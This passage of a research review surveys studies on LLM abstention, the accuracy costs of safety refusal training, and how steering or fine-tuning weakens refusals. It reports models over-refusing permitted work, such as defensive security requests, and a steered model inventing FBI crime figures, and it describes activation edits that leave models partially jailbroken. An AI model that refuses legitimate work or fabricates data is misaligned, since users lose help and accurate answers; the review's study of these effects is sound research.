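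Training began with supervised fine-tuning on 4,600 examples, followed by reinforcement learning on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable problems. About 30% were unanswerable, and these came from the dataset made for *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. For an answerable problem, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". For an unanswerable problem, the reward was 0.3 for "I don't know", plus another 0.7 if the model correctly explained what was missing. Any response that followed the required format also received 1 point.

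This reward doesn't teach the model to admit ignorance. Let $u$ be the probability that a problem has no answer, and $p$ the probability that the model's answer is right if the problem has one. Without the format point, answering earns $(1-u)p$ on average, and declining earns at most $u-(1-u)=2u-1$. If the problem certainly has an answer, $u$ is 0, and guessing is better than declining even when $p$ is 1%. A model that maximized this reward would therefore guess Schlingensief's occupation instead of admitting that it didn't know.

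The table compares the finished model with the original and with two alternatives, one trained without unanswerable problems and the other without a penalty for saying "I don't know" to an answerable problem.

| Model | Unanswerable: declined | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.4% | 48.8% | 18.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 57.2% | 20.4% |
| No unanswerable training problems | 4.4% | 67.5% | 0.5% |
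| No penalty for over-abstention | 82.4% | 46.1% | 36.2% |

Abstain-R1 declined far more unanswerable questions than the original model and got more answerable ones right. It also correctly explained what was missing in 55% of the unanswerable questions, up from less than 1%. However, its accuracy on answerable questions was about 10 percentage points lower than that of a version trained without unanswerable problems. Of the answerable questions it attempted, Abstain-R1 got 72% right, compared with 68% for that version.

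Many of the test questions came from the same sources as the training data. The gains were smaller on two tests unlike anything in training. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 82% to 91% on one and from 30% to 40% on the other.

Models also have trouble telling a flawed question from a gap in their own knowledge. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 leading models on more than 3,500 questions and found that even the best could not reliably tell the two apart. Models that answered accurately were not always good at this. The distinction matters because a model should ask the user to clarify a flawed question, but might search the web to fill a gap in its knowledge. Reinforcement learning on specially made data improved two Qwen3 models at this task without reducing their accuracy.

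### How learning new facts erodes abstention

Further training can quickly undo abstention. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) took Llama and Qwen chat models that already abstained on unfamiliar facts and fine-tuned each model on one of three sets of new facts, two invented and one taken from news in the first half of 2025. They then asked questions the models had no way of answering and had people judge whether each reply admitted this.

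After ordinary fine-tuning of all parameters, the models never abstained. In one example, the researchers asked Llama whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025. The original model replied that it wasn't aware of such an announcement. After learning unrelated facts, it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy", and a copy trained with a lighter method answered Ringo Starr. The correct answer was Pope Francis.

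R-Tuning gave little protection, with abstention rates between 0% and 19%. Mixing other data into the training helped more, but the rates still ranged from 49% to 81%.

SEAT freezes a random 80% of the model's parameters, which limits how far training can change its activations. It also copies each training example, replacing the real subject with a fictional name, and penalises the model for responding to the copy differently than it would have before this training. If the model would have said that it doesn't recognise the fictional person, it learns to keep saying so.

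With SEAT, the models abstained on 95–100% of the questions and still learned the new facts almost perfectly. Both parts of the method contributed. A Llama model trained on one of the invented sets abstained on 81% of the questions with frozen parameters alone, 63% with the fictional names alone and 95% with both. The models also correctly recalled 99% of a set of familiar facts, so they hadn't started declining every question.

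SEAT needs no examples labelled "I don't know". It uses the original model's responses to unfamiliar names as its training signal, so it can only preserve abstention that the model already has.

Refusal training could weaken abstention in the same way, because its harmless examples may contain facts that the model hasn't learned. Shen and colleagues trained on new facts and not on safety data, so their experiments don't show whether refusal training has this effect.

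### Whether one kind of declining brings another

Zhang, Diao and colleagues describe declining to answer as a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. Their models abstained usefully on topics outside their training data, but abstention can spread to questions that a model used to answer well. After Wei and colleagues applied R-Tuning to a Llama model using factual questions, it declined to answer 91% of a set of school maths problems, although the original model had got 83% of them right. Some of those refusals may have been justified, because fine-tuning the model on the correct answers to the same factual questions cut its maths accuracy to 16%. TruthRL's model declined only 3% of the maths problems and got 85% right.

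Generalizing abstention from one subject to another is also a smaller step than generalizing from safety refusals to abstention. Training on all of CoCoNot, a dataset Brahman and colleagues published in 2024, can't show whether safety refusals teach a model to abstain, because the dataset contains examples of both. If the model abstains more afterward, the examples of abstention are the most obvious explanation. *Abstain-R1* also cautions that gains from this kind of fine-tuning often don't carry over to requests unlike the training examples.

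Son and colleagues trained three models on safety data alone, which makes their experiments a better test. All three models then declined more factual questions, but only Qwen's remaining answers became more accurate. So safety refusal training has not consistently produced the kind of abstention that makes answers more reliable. Researchers have produced it by using data or rewards specific to abstention, or by adding a filter.

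The Qwen result is the best evidence that safety training can help. Judging from the published figures, roughly two thirds of the model's additional refusals on TriviaQA replaced wrong answers, compared with 40% if it had declined at random. A filter on the original Qwen model may still do better without safety training, while answering the same share of questions.

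## Correct answers that safety training withholds or damages

Safety training can deprive users of correct answers even if the model keeps all of its knowledge. *Withheld knowledge* is a correct answer that a model could give but refuses to give. *Lost ability* is a drop in the accuracy of the answers the model does give. Withheld knowledge is the better-supported problem, since it appears in many models and can persist when training preserves ability. Lost ability has been much larger in some experiments, but those experiments fine-tuned reasoning models on safety examples alone, and later methods avoid most of the loss.

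### Telling withheld knowledge from lost ability

Suppose a model answers 1,000 harmless questions and gets 700 right. After safety training, copy A refuses 100 of those 700 questions and answers everything else as before. Copy B refuses nothing but now gets 100 of the 700 wrong. Both copies score 60%, because ordinary accuracy counts a refusal the same as a wrong answer.

Comparing the same questions before and after training can. Let $W$ be the number of questions that the model used to get right and now refuses, $B$ the number it used to get right and now gets wrong, and $F$ the number it newly gets right. The number of right answers then falls by

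$$
W+B-F.
$$

For copy A, $W$ is 100 and the other two are zero. For copy B, $B$ is 100.

A quicker method is to score only the questions the model still answers. *SafeMol* (2026), which presents a safety method for models that work with molecules, does this because counting refusals as bad answers can make the remaining answers look worse than they are. But this method can mislead too. Copy A gets 600 of its 900 answers right, or 67%, which looks like a small loss of ability from the original model's 70%, even though the original model got the same 600 of those 900 questions right.

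Even a large $W$ doesn't prove that the model still has the knowledge, because training may have damaged the answers the model refuses to give. To check, researchers need another way to get an answer from the trained model, such as suppressing its refusal direction or reading the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) compared hazardous questions that two 8-billion-parameter models often refused with hazardous questions they never refused, and found that the models had the knowledge to answer correctly about equally often in both groups.

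### Survey answers that models hold back

The most detailed evidence of withheld knowledge concerns opinions rather than facts. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) put 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index to 26 models. The questions covered 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Some prompts told the model to imagine being Jordanian, for example, while others asked how an average Jordanian would respond.

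The researchers classed 29 questions as sensitive because safety training often targets their topics, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. They classed another 47 as benign, including one about how important family is, and the rest as in between.

Each answer $\hat y$ received a score for how close it was to the country's average survey response $y$:

$$
\text{score}=1-\frac{|\hat y-y|}{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}.
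$$

When a model declined, Zahraei and colleagues looked at the probabilities for the first word or word fragment of its reply. They kept only the valid survey options and calculated the average answer those probabilities implied. If a model gives options 1 to 4 probabilities of 10%, 20%, 60% and 10%, the implied answer is 2.7. If the survey average is 3.0, the score is 0.9. When models did answer, their most probable option matched the answer they gave 92.5% of the time, so the probabilities are a reasonable guide.

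Instruction-tuned models declined 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. These figures include any reply that didn't give a survey option, so some may be abstentions rather than safety refusals. The 11.5-point difference is therefore a better estimate than 23.9% of how often safety training made the models decline sensitive questions.

On the sensitive questions, the answers that models withheld scored 0.718 on average, while the answers they gave scored 0.690. This comparison slightly favours the withheld answers, because averaging over several options lets errors in opposite directions cancel out. But when the researchers used implied averages for both groups and compared them within the same questions, the withheld answers still scored 0.025 higher.

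By the covariance identity, when a model refuses questions it would have answered better than average, its average error on the rest goes up. The effect here is small. If a model declines 24% of the questions, and its answers would score 0.718 on those and 0.690 on the others, its average error is 0.310 on the questions it answers and would be 0.303 if it answered them all. The larger problem is that users get no answer to nearly a quarter of the sensitive questions.

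The wording of the prompt can reverse this effect. When models were asked to imagine being from a country, the answers they withheld were closer to the survey data than those they gave. When the prompt asked about an average person from that country, they declined fewer sensitive questions (17.6% instead of 24.1%), and the answers they still withheld were further from the data than those they gave. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the third-person wording lets models give accurate answers they would otherwise withhold, so the answers they still withhold are mostly poor.

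Refusals and accuracy both changed during post-training of the OLMo-32B models, as measured on English prompts that told the model to imagine being from the country.

| Training stage | Sensitive questions declined | Score of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| After DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| After RLVR | 35.7% | 0.667 |

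Refusals nearly quadrupled after supervised fine-tuning, but the answers the model still gave did not get worse. Later models may have avoided worse answers by declining the hardest questions, so Zahraei and colleagues compared only the questions that models in the smaller OLMo-7B series answered at all four stages. The score still rose, from 0.513 in the base model to 0.581 after DPO.

Two experiments show more directly that models can hold back answers they have. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, changing the strength of the refusal direction moved the share of questions it declined from 0% to 100%. When the direction was weak enough, the model gave the answer its probabilities had implied. The researchers tested each setting on only 20 questions, and at one of the settings that weakened refusal, their filter flagged 11 of the 20 replies as incoherent.

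The other experiment used pairs of prompts containing the same question about two different countries. A Tülu model answered for one country and declined for the other. Copying activations from the answered prompt into the declined one made the model answer in 42 of 48 pairs. Copying activations from the declined prompt into the answered one made it decline in only 7.

### How far the survey evidence goes

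A high score means that an answer matches average opinion in a country, not that it is factually correct. A developer may also have good reasons not to let a model express such an opinion in the first person. The withheld answers were only weakly connected to the country in the prompt, so they may reflect knowledge of the region more than knowledge of a specific country such as Jordan.

The result also rests on 29 sensitive questions. Zahraei and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 222 questions that three language models rated most sensitive. Withheld answers then scored no higher on average than given ones, although their full spread of probabilities still matched the spread of survey responses slightly better. The researchers conclude that the effect is specific to the narrow set of topics that safety training targets.

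Three people checked 500 replies that an automatic judge had labelled as refusals and found that 27% contained a real answer. Excluding replies that were probably mislabelled raised the advantage of withheld answers from 0.025 to 0.030, so these mistakes don't explain the result.

Some poor answers had nothing to do with refusal. Models answered many questions about gender equality readily but inaccurately, so refusing less on that topic would only produce more bad answers. Models can also avoid the trade-off. GPT-5 scored 0.756 on sensitive questions with third-person prompts, the best result of any model, and declined them slightly less often than benign questions. Larger models did not consistently decline more or fewer sensitive questions, which suggests that the differences between models come from training rather than size.

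The stages of post-training differ in more than their safety data, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of refusal training. It does show that models can decline questions they have a good answer to, and that they do so more often on topics that safety training targets.

### Reasoning models that score lower after safety training

Much stronger evidence of lost accuracy comes from reasoning models. Training a model to reason at length can weaken its earlier safety training, so developers may add safety examples afterwards. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this step on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model.

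They fine-tuned each copy of the model on 1,000 examples of harmful requests from one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every response had the same short piece of reasoning followed by a flat refusal. In SafeChain, the responses contained long chains of reasoning. The tests were AIME24 (30 competition maths problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 maths problems).

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
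|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on terse refusals lowered the model's average accuracy by 31 percentage points, more than the earlier reasoning training had raised it. Training on SafeChain, whose safety examples include reasoning, lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to 31% of the harmful test prompts. The comparison therefore doesn't show that including reasoning would reduce the loss of accuracy at the same level of safety.

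Two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models also lost about 15 points on GPQA after training on DirectRefusal. One of them, a distilled DeepSeek model, lost only 1 point when trained on SafeChain instead. A larger DeepSeek model had generated the SafeChain responses, and Huang and colleagues suspected that safety data does less damage when it resembles the model's own output.

### Is the lost accuracy really lost ability?

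Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that suspicion in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* by asking a reasoning model to restate the safety examples in its own words and then fine-tuning it on the restated examples. The table shows average accuracy on four reasoning and knowledge tests for s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' model. The last column shows the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered after training on the original examples.

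| Safety data | Accuracy, original examples | Accuracy, restated examples | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | 100% |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 50% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 49% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 81% |

Restating the examples recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost with DirectRefusal, while the average safety score stayed above 96%. In a larger, 32-billion-parameter model, DirectRefusal lowered accuracy from 68% to 47%, while the restated examples lowered it only to 60%. These results support the idea that unfamiliar wording causes much of the damage.

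STAR-1 and R1-ACT both include reasoning about safety, but R1-ACT lowered the smaller model's accuracy almost as much as the terse refusals did. Including reasoning therefore isn't enough to prevent a loss of accuracy.

Accuracy scores alone don't show whether a model got a problem wrong or refused it. Xie and colleagues found that the model trained with DirectRefusal relied on stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question", which they use to explain why its responses to maths problems shared so few words with the original model's. If it used these phrases on maths problems, some of its apparent loss of accuracy may come from refusing problems it could still solve.

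R1-ACT is better evidence of lost ability. After training on it, the model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 81% to 20%. The model still answered 81% of harmless prompts that look dangerous, so it is unlikely to have refused most maths problems, which don't look dangerous. Counting refusals and wrong answers separately on the same maths problems would show how much of each loss in accuracy came from lost ability rather than refusal.

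### Training that protects reasoning

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, show that even terse refusals need not do much damage. They used DirectRefusal but restricted how training could change the model. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes each table of parameters $M$ and adds the product of two much smaller tables, $P$ and $Q$:

$$
M'=M+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,PQ.
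$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the change and $r$, the *rank*, limits its complexity. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, ordinary fine-tuning can adjust nearly 17 million numbers separately, while a rank of 1 leaves only 8,192 to train.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested three distilled DeepSeek models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on maths, science and coding. A rank-1 update was enough to make the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and it kept their accuracy close to that of the original models. Accuracy dropped slightly in a few cases, such as the largest model's coding, while the smallest model improved. A rank-1 update is probably enough because refusing requires only a simple change to the model, and full fine-tuning also makes many unnecessary ones.

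Xue and Mirzasoleiman found this method ineffective for chat models without reasoning training. Xie and colleagues tried a similar method with DirectRefusal on s1.1-7B. The model kept its accuracy, but its scores on three safety tests didn't change, so the training had apparently done very little. With the restated examples, the same light training raised the average safety score from 38% to 99% without reducing accuracy.

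Developers can also train on safety and reasoning together. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, did this with reinforcement learning. At each step, the training algorithm calculates one change to the parameters that would improve safety, $s$, and another that would improve reasoning, $g$. If the two conflict, meaning that their product $s\cdot g$ is negative, it removes the conflicting part of the safety change:

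$$
s'=s-\frac{s\cdot g}{\|g\|^2}\,g.
$$

For example, if $s=(-1,2)$ and $g=(1,0)$, the safety change becomes $(0,2)$, which no longer moves the model in the direction that would harm reasoning. The guarantee is approximate because it holds only for very small steps.

The table compares this method with supervised fine-tuning on STAR-1 in three distilled DeepSeek models. Each figure is an average over two maths tests, two coding tests and one knowledge test.

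| Parameters | Before safety training | After STAR-1 | After SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9% | 43.5% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion | 65.5% | 61.5% | 64.8% |
| 14 billion | 73.4% | 68.7% | 73.8% |

SAVeR² left average accuracy almost unchanged, although the 7-billion-parameter model lost 6 points on one of the coding tests. In DeepSeek-R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters, the method lowered accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU from 86.6% to 85.3%. STAR-1 lowered these models' average accuracy by only 2 to 5 points, compared with 17 points for s1.1-7B in Xie and colleagues' experiment. The damage from the same safety data can therefore vary widely with the model and how researchers train and test it.

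A model can remain able to solve difficult problems while refusing many more harmless requests. On three tests of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the original 7-billion-parameter model refused an average of 5%, while the SAVeR² version refused 48%. This appears to be the same version that kept its accuracy in the table, because their safety scores match. Adding harmless examples to the training data lowered the refusal rate to 22%, still more than four times the original rate.

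*ThinkSafe* (2026) likewise has reasoning models write their own safety examples to keep the data close to what each model would normally produce.

Fine-tuning for refusal can also have mixed effects on other tests. *PsychoSafe* (2026) trained a model to refuse in a more psychologically supportive way and reports that the model's MMLU score fell by about 4 points, while its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, rose by 3. Mixing safety examples into broader training avoided such losses in the Tülu models.

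### Refused questions in medicine and security

Models seem to refuse ordinary medical questions too rarely to lose many correct answers. *HealMed* (2026) asked four commercial models open-ended questions in nine languages, with 400 responses per language. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the questions, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, o4-mini refused 0.03% and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Even if GPT-4o would have answered every refused question correctly, refusals lowered its overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Most of its refusals were in Swahili and Zulu, where it refused 1.5% and 2% of questions.

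*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested models on medical questions that came with false evidence. An automatic check of 1,600 responses found no refusals, even for some potentially hazardous questions. The false evidence often misled the models, so refusing too little can also make medical answers unreliable.

Models refuse more often when they have to act. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models harmless instructions for a healthcare robot. The models refused 11.9% of them on average, though most refused fewer than 10%.

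Excessive caution can also take forms that a count of refusals would miss. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) examines models that check cancer treatment recommendations. Instead of refusing to answer, a model may wrongly label a partly supported recommendation as unsupported. The paper calls this "clinical over-refusal", but it also uses the term for the opposite mistake, labeling such a recommendation as fully supported.

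Over-refusal is a bigger problem in computer security, where defenders and attackers use the same vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

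The models refused 44% of requests for help making systems harder to attack and 34% of requests to analyse malicious software, but no requests to analyse logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. Yuan and colleagues also single out cybersecurity as an area where refusal training is too inflexible.

The models refused more often when a request stated that the work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that included such a statement. When the researchers rewrote the refused requests without it, the refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell to 13.7%. At least some refusals therefore depended on the wording of the request rather than the task.

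Campbell and colleagues counted both refusals and replies that gave only general guidance, so their 12.2% measures lost help. The share of requests that would otherwise have received a correct and useful answer could be considerably lower. Finding that share would require getting answers to the refused requests and having security experts grade them.

### What the two costs depend on

The evidence that safety training makes models withhold correct answers is stronger than the evidence that it damages their ability, because researchers have seen models produce the withheld answers. The evidence for lost ability comes mostly from accuracy scores that don't separate wrong answers from refusals. R1-ACT suggests that the loss can be real, but results from light updates, restated examples and mixed training show that safety training doesn't have to cause it.

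How many correct answers a model withholds depends mainly on the topic, the wording of the request and how well its training data separates harmless requests from harmful ones. It may withhold almost none on routine medical questions but a substantial number on computer security. How much ability the model loses depends more on how far training changes it. The change tends to be larger when developers update every parameter and train only on unfamiliar safety examples.

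There is no reliable overall estimate of how many correct answers safety training withholds or damages. Researchers could usefully ask a model the same factual questions before and after refusal training, count $W$, $B$ and $F$, and then retrieve the trained model's answers to the questions it refused. Sun and colleagues' models would be good candidates, since their accuracy stayed nearly unchanged while over-refusal rose sharply.

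## What happens to safety refusals when a model is made more truthful

Some edits that raise a language model's score on a test of truthfulness also make it answer more harmful requests. In the most detailed experiment so far, safety collapsed only when the edits were strong. Other researchers have improved truthfulness and safety together, and fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals without making a model more truthful. The loss of safety therefore looks like a side effect of particular ways of changing a model rather than a general trade-off between truth and safety.

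### Editing a model to be more truthful

Researchers can try to make a model more truthful by changing its activations as it runs, without retraining it. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) tested how two such methods affect safety. Inference-time intervention (ITI) strengthens certain attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. TruthX shifts activations along a direction associated with true answers.

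Both methods raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, but also made the model answer more of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and StrongReject. With ITI, three Llama 2 chat models gave unsafe replies to 9% to 26% of the AdvBench prompts. The paper gives no matching figures for the unedited Llama 2 models, so it is unclear how many of these unsafe replies ITI caused.

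The researchers then found a single direction in Llama 3's activations that was linked to hallucination. They pushed the activations towards or away from that direction at several strengths, and another model judged whether Llama 3's replies to harmful prompts were unsafe.

| Push | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe replies, AdvBench | Unsafe replies, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards hallucination, strength 1 | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
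| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Away, strength 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Away, strength 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Away, strength 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| Away, strength 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| Away, strength 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

The mildest push away from hallucination slightly lowered accuracy. At strength 2, accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points, or at most ten more right answers on TruthfulQA's 817 questions. The model also gave about seven more unsafe replies to the roughly 500 AdvBench prompts.

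Nearly all of the safety loss came at strength 3 and above, as did 10.5 of the 11.7 points gained on TruthfulQA. For this edit on this model, no setting clearly improved truthfulness while leaving refusals almost intact.

### Heads that support both errors and refusals

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the cause in the attention heads. They disabled one head at a time and measured how much the log-probability of a wrong answer fell ($I_{\text{wrong}}$) and how much that of the right answer fell ($I_{\text{right}}$). The difference shows which answer the head favours:

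$$
C=I_{\text{wrong}}-I_{\text{right}}.
$$

If disabling a head lowers the first by 0.5 and the second by 0.1, $C$ is 0.4, so the head favours the wrong answer. A negative $C$ means it favours the right one.

A similar comparison identified heads that support refusing harmful requests, and a notable number of these also favoured wrong answers. Pushing the model away from hallucination weakened both the refusal heads and the heads that favoured wrong answers. Disrupting 20 of the overlapping heads in the original model also weakened its refusals.

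Part of the overlap could come from the test format. Both comparisons used questions with two options, A and B, so a head that helps the model choose a letter could appear in both groups. The researchers also searched for refusal heads using only prompts where their steering had already overcome the model's refusals. They compared the disrupted model with the intact one, but not with a model with 20 other heads disrupted.

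Models with separate directions for harm and ignorance could still plausibly use shared heads for both, because one head can carry several signals. But sharing heads doesn't by itself mean that truthfulness and safety will conflict. In *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) also argued for a common mechanism, based on two older models that process both images and text. They found that methods for reducing hallucination instead made the models less likely to comply with harmful requests.

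### Damage, or a preference for answering

A strong edit may simply disrupt the model. Some of the steered Llama model's published replies begin with non-words such as "I'm't", which suggests that this happened. Depending on the scoring, a disrupted model could still do better on TruthfulQA. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) used a version of the test with four or five options per question, so random guessing would score 20–25%. If the steering experiment used a similar version, a model that started at 14.4% could gain several points by choosing more randomly.

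If the questions were open-ended, the edited model could have scored higher just by answering more of them. For example, if the original model answered half of the questions and the edited model answered 91%, accuracy over all questions would rise from 14.4% to 26.1% even with answers that were no more accurate. The same tendency to answer would also produce more replies to harmful requests.

An example in the paper shows that answering a question can be mistaken for truthfulness. The original model refuses a question about race and crime, while the "truthful" reply lists six crime rates and attributes them to the FBI. All six figures end in 44.6 or 44.9, so the model probably made them up.

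Several controls could separate these explanations:

- *Random pushes.* If equally strong pushes in random directions weaken refusals just as much, the cause is probably general damage. A test of unrelated abilities at each strength would also help.
- *Separate counts.* Counting right, wrong and declined answers on TruthfulQA would show whether the model became more accurate or just answered more often.
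- *Removing the overlap.* If researchers remove the part of the edit that affects refusal, and the gain in truthfulness remains while safety recovers, the two are separable.

The steering experiment had none of these controls, but work on other models provides some of the missing evidence.

### Similar edits in other models

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues edited six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to change various behaviours, including hallucination. An edit's effect on safety usually correlated with its overlap with the model's refusal direction, but removing that overlap reduced the effect by only about 15–25% in the five larger models. Scores on two knowledge tests mostly changed little, which is evidence against general damage to the models being the main cause. Most of the effect remains unexplained, possibly because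 a single direction captures only part of how a model refuses.

*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering a model towards a particular output format, an edit unrelated to truthfulness, can also weaken refusals.

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication. It applied five editing methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and rejected any edit that changed the models' responses to ordinary instructions too much. With this filter, edits meant to reduce hallucination typically changed the rate of harmful answers by only 0.8 percentage points.

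Many of those edits also did little to reduce hallucination, so their small effect on safety is unsurprising. But two methods raised Llama's accuracy on factual questions to roughly one and a half times its starting level. When the researchers dropped the filter and applied each edit only to prompts similar to those it was designed for, one kind of edit left Llama "partially jailbroken". Limiting how much an edit disturbs ordinary behaviour may therefore prevent much of the damage to safety.

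Siu and colleagues also tested the reverse by suppressing refusals, which should make a model more truthful if refusals hold truthfulness back. Hallucination scores shifted by about 3 points, mostly for the worse, while scores on a pair of tests that includes TruthfulQA shifted by nearly 7 points, mostly for the better. Any apparent trade-off may therefore depend on which test of truthfulness researchers choose.

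### Losing refusals through harmless training

Refusals can also weaken when nobody is trying to change a model's truthfulness. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 chat model on ordinary instruction datasets made both less safe, and that poorly chosen training settings made the problem worse. The loss of safety varied between categories of harm, perhaps because the original safety training had covered some better than others.

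Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar effect after fine-tuning two models on harmless common-sense questions. The table includes ordinary fine-tuning, the lighter LoRA method and the researchers' own method for protecting refusals. Reasoning accuracy is an average over seven tests, and the TruthfulQA scores come from a standard multiple-choice version of that test.

| Model and training | Reasoning accuracy | TruthfulQA | Unsafe replies, AdvBench | Unsafe replies, StrongReject |
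|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 67.2% | 34.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.7% | 34.6% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| LoRA | 76.4% | 33.2% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| With refusals protected | 75.1% | 36.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 65.2% | 47.3% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.0% | 47.5% | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| LoRA | 76.1% | 43.8% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| With refusals protected | 74.0% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

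The reasoning averages for ordinary fine-tuning come from the individual test scores, because the published averages (56.2% for Llama and 61.3% for Qwen) don't match those scores.

Ordinary fine-tuning made Llama much less safe but barely changed its TruthfulQA score. LoRA improved Llama's reasoning far more than ordinary fine-tuning did and reduced its safety less, which suggests that losing refusals isn't necessary for better answers. The size of the loss also depends on the model, since Qwen's refusals on AdvBench hardly changed.

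The researchers think the loss occurs because fine-tuning weakens the shared heads, which support both wrong answers and refusals. But if that were the whole explanation, Llama's TruthfulQA score should probably have risen too.

A broader shift towards answering could also be responsible, since the fine-tuning data rewards answers and gives models no reason to decline. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, learning new facts eliminated models' abstention too, so harmless training can erode both abstention and safety refusals. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies a more specific version of this risk: when a model that learns to answer harmless prompts it used to refuse also starts answering harmful ones. Its results matter for efforts to reduce over-refusal, which also teach models to answer such harmless prompts.

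### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a remedy meant to preserve refusals while the model learns something else. They use a sparse autoencoder to split the activity of the overlapping heads into separate features, then select the features linked to refusal but not to hallucination. At each training step, they remove the part of the update that would alter those features. Sun and colleagues used similar arithmetic to protect reasoning during safety training.

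Compared with LoRA, the method reduced unsafe replies in both models but lowered reasoning accuracy by 1 to 2 points. TruthfulQA scores were about 2 points higher than the original models' scores.

The protection was much weaker when the method protected random features instead of refusal features. On StrongReject, for example, Qwen gave unsafe replies to 7.0% of prompts with random features and 1.6% with refusal features. The difference was larger when a tenth of the training data was harmful. In that setting, Llama gave unsafe replies to 40% of AdvBench prompts with random features and 4% with refusal features. This is good evidence that the method protects something specific to refusal.

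However, the method has not solved the problem in the steering experiment. The researchers applied it to fine-tuning on common-sense questions and did not combine it with ITI, TruthX or a strong push away from hallucination. The method may not preserve refusals when truthfulness rises by 10 points instead of 2. The researchers also did not test for over-refusal, so safety could have improved partly because the model refuses more of everything. Training the sparse autoencoder took a billion tokens (words or word fragments) of text, which makes the method less practical for developers who only want to fine-tune a model.

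### Raising truthfulness and safety together

Training can produce larger gains in truthfulness without a loss of safety. *When the Model Said ‘No Comment’, We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) presents AlignX, a method that aims to make models helpful, harmless and honest at the same time. Across four models, it improved a combined score for truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA by 110% and reduced safety violations by 4.3%. A model can't score well by declining every question, because its answers also have to be informative. The drop in safety violations shows that safety didn't decline, but not that refusals were unchanged, because a safety violation is not the same as a missed refusal.

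Training models to follow human preferences has also affected their truthfulness differently. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, it lowered TruthfulQA accuracy by an average of 25%, while GPT-4's accuracy on the test rose considerably during post-training. A fixed trade-off between truth and safety would not explain these opposite results, or how AlignX improved both truthfulness and safety.

Strong edits to activations can still weaken refusals. In Llama, increasing the strength by one step raised the share of unsafe replies on AdvBench from 2% to 28%, so developers who use these edits to reduce hallucination should test refusals at the strength they plan to use.

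## Whether safety and accuracy move together across released models

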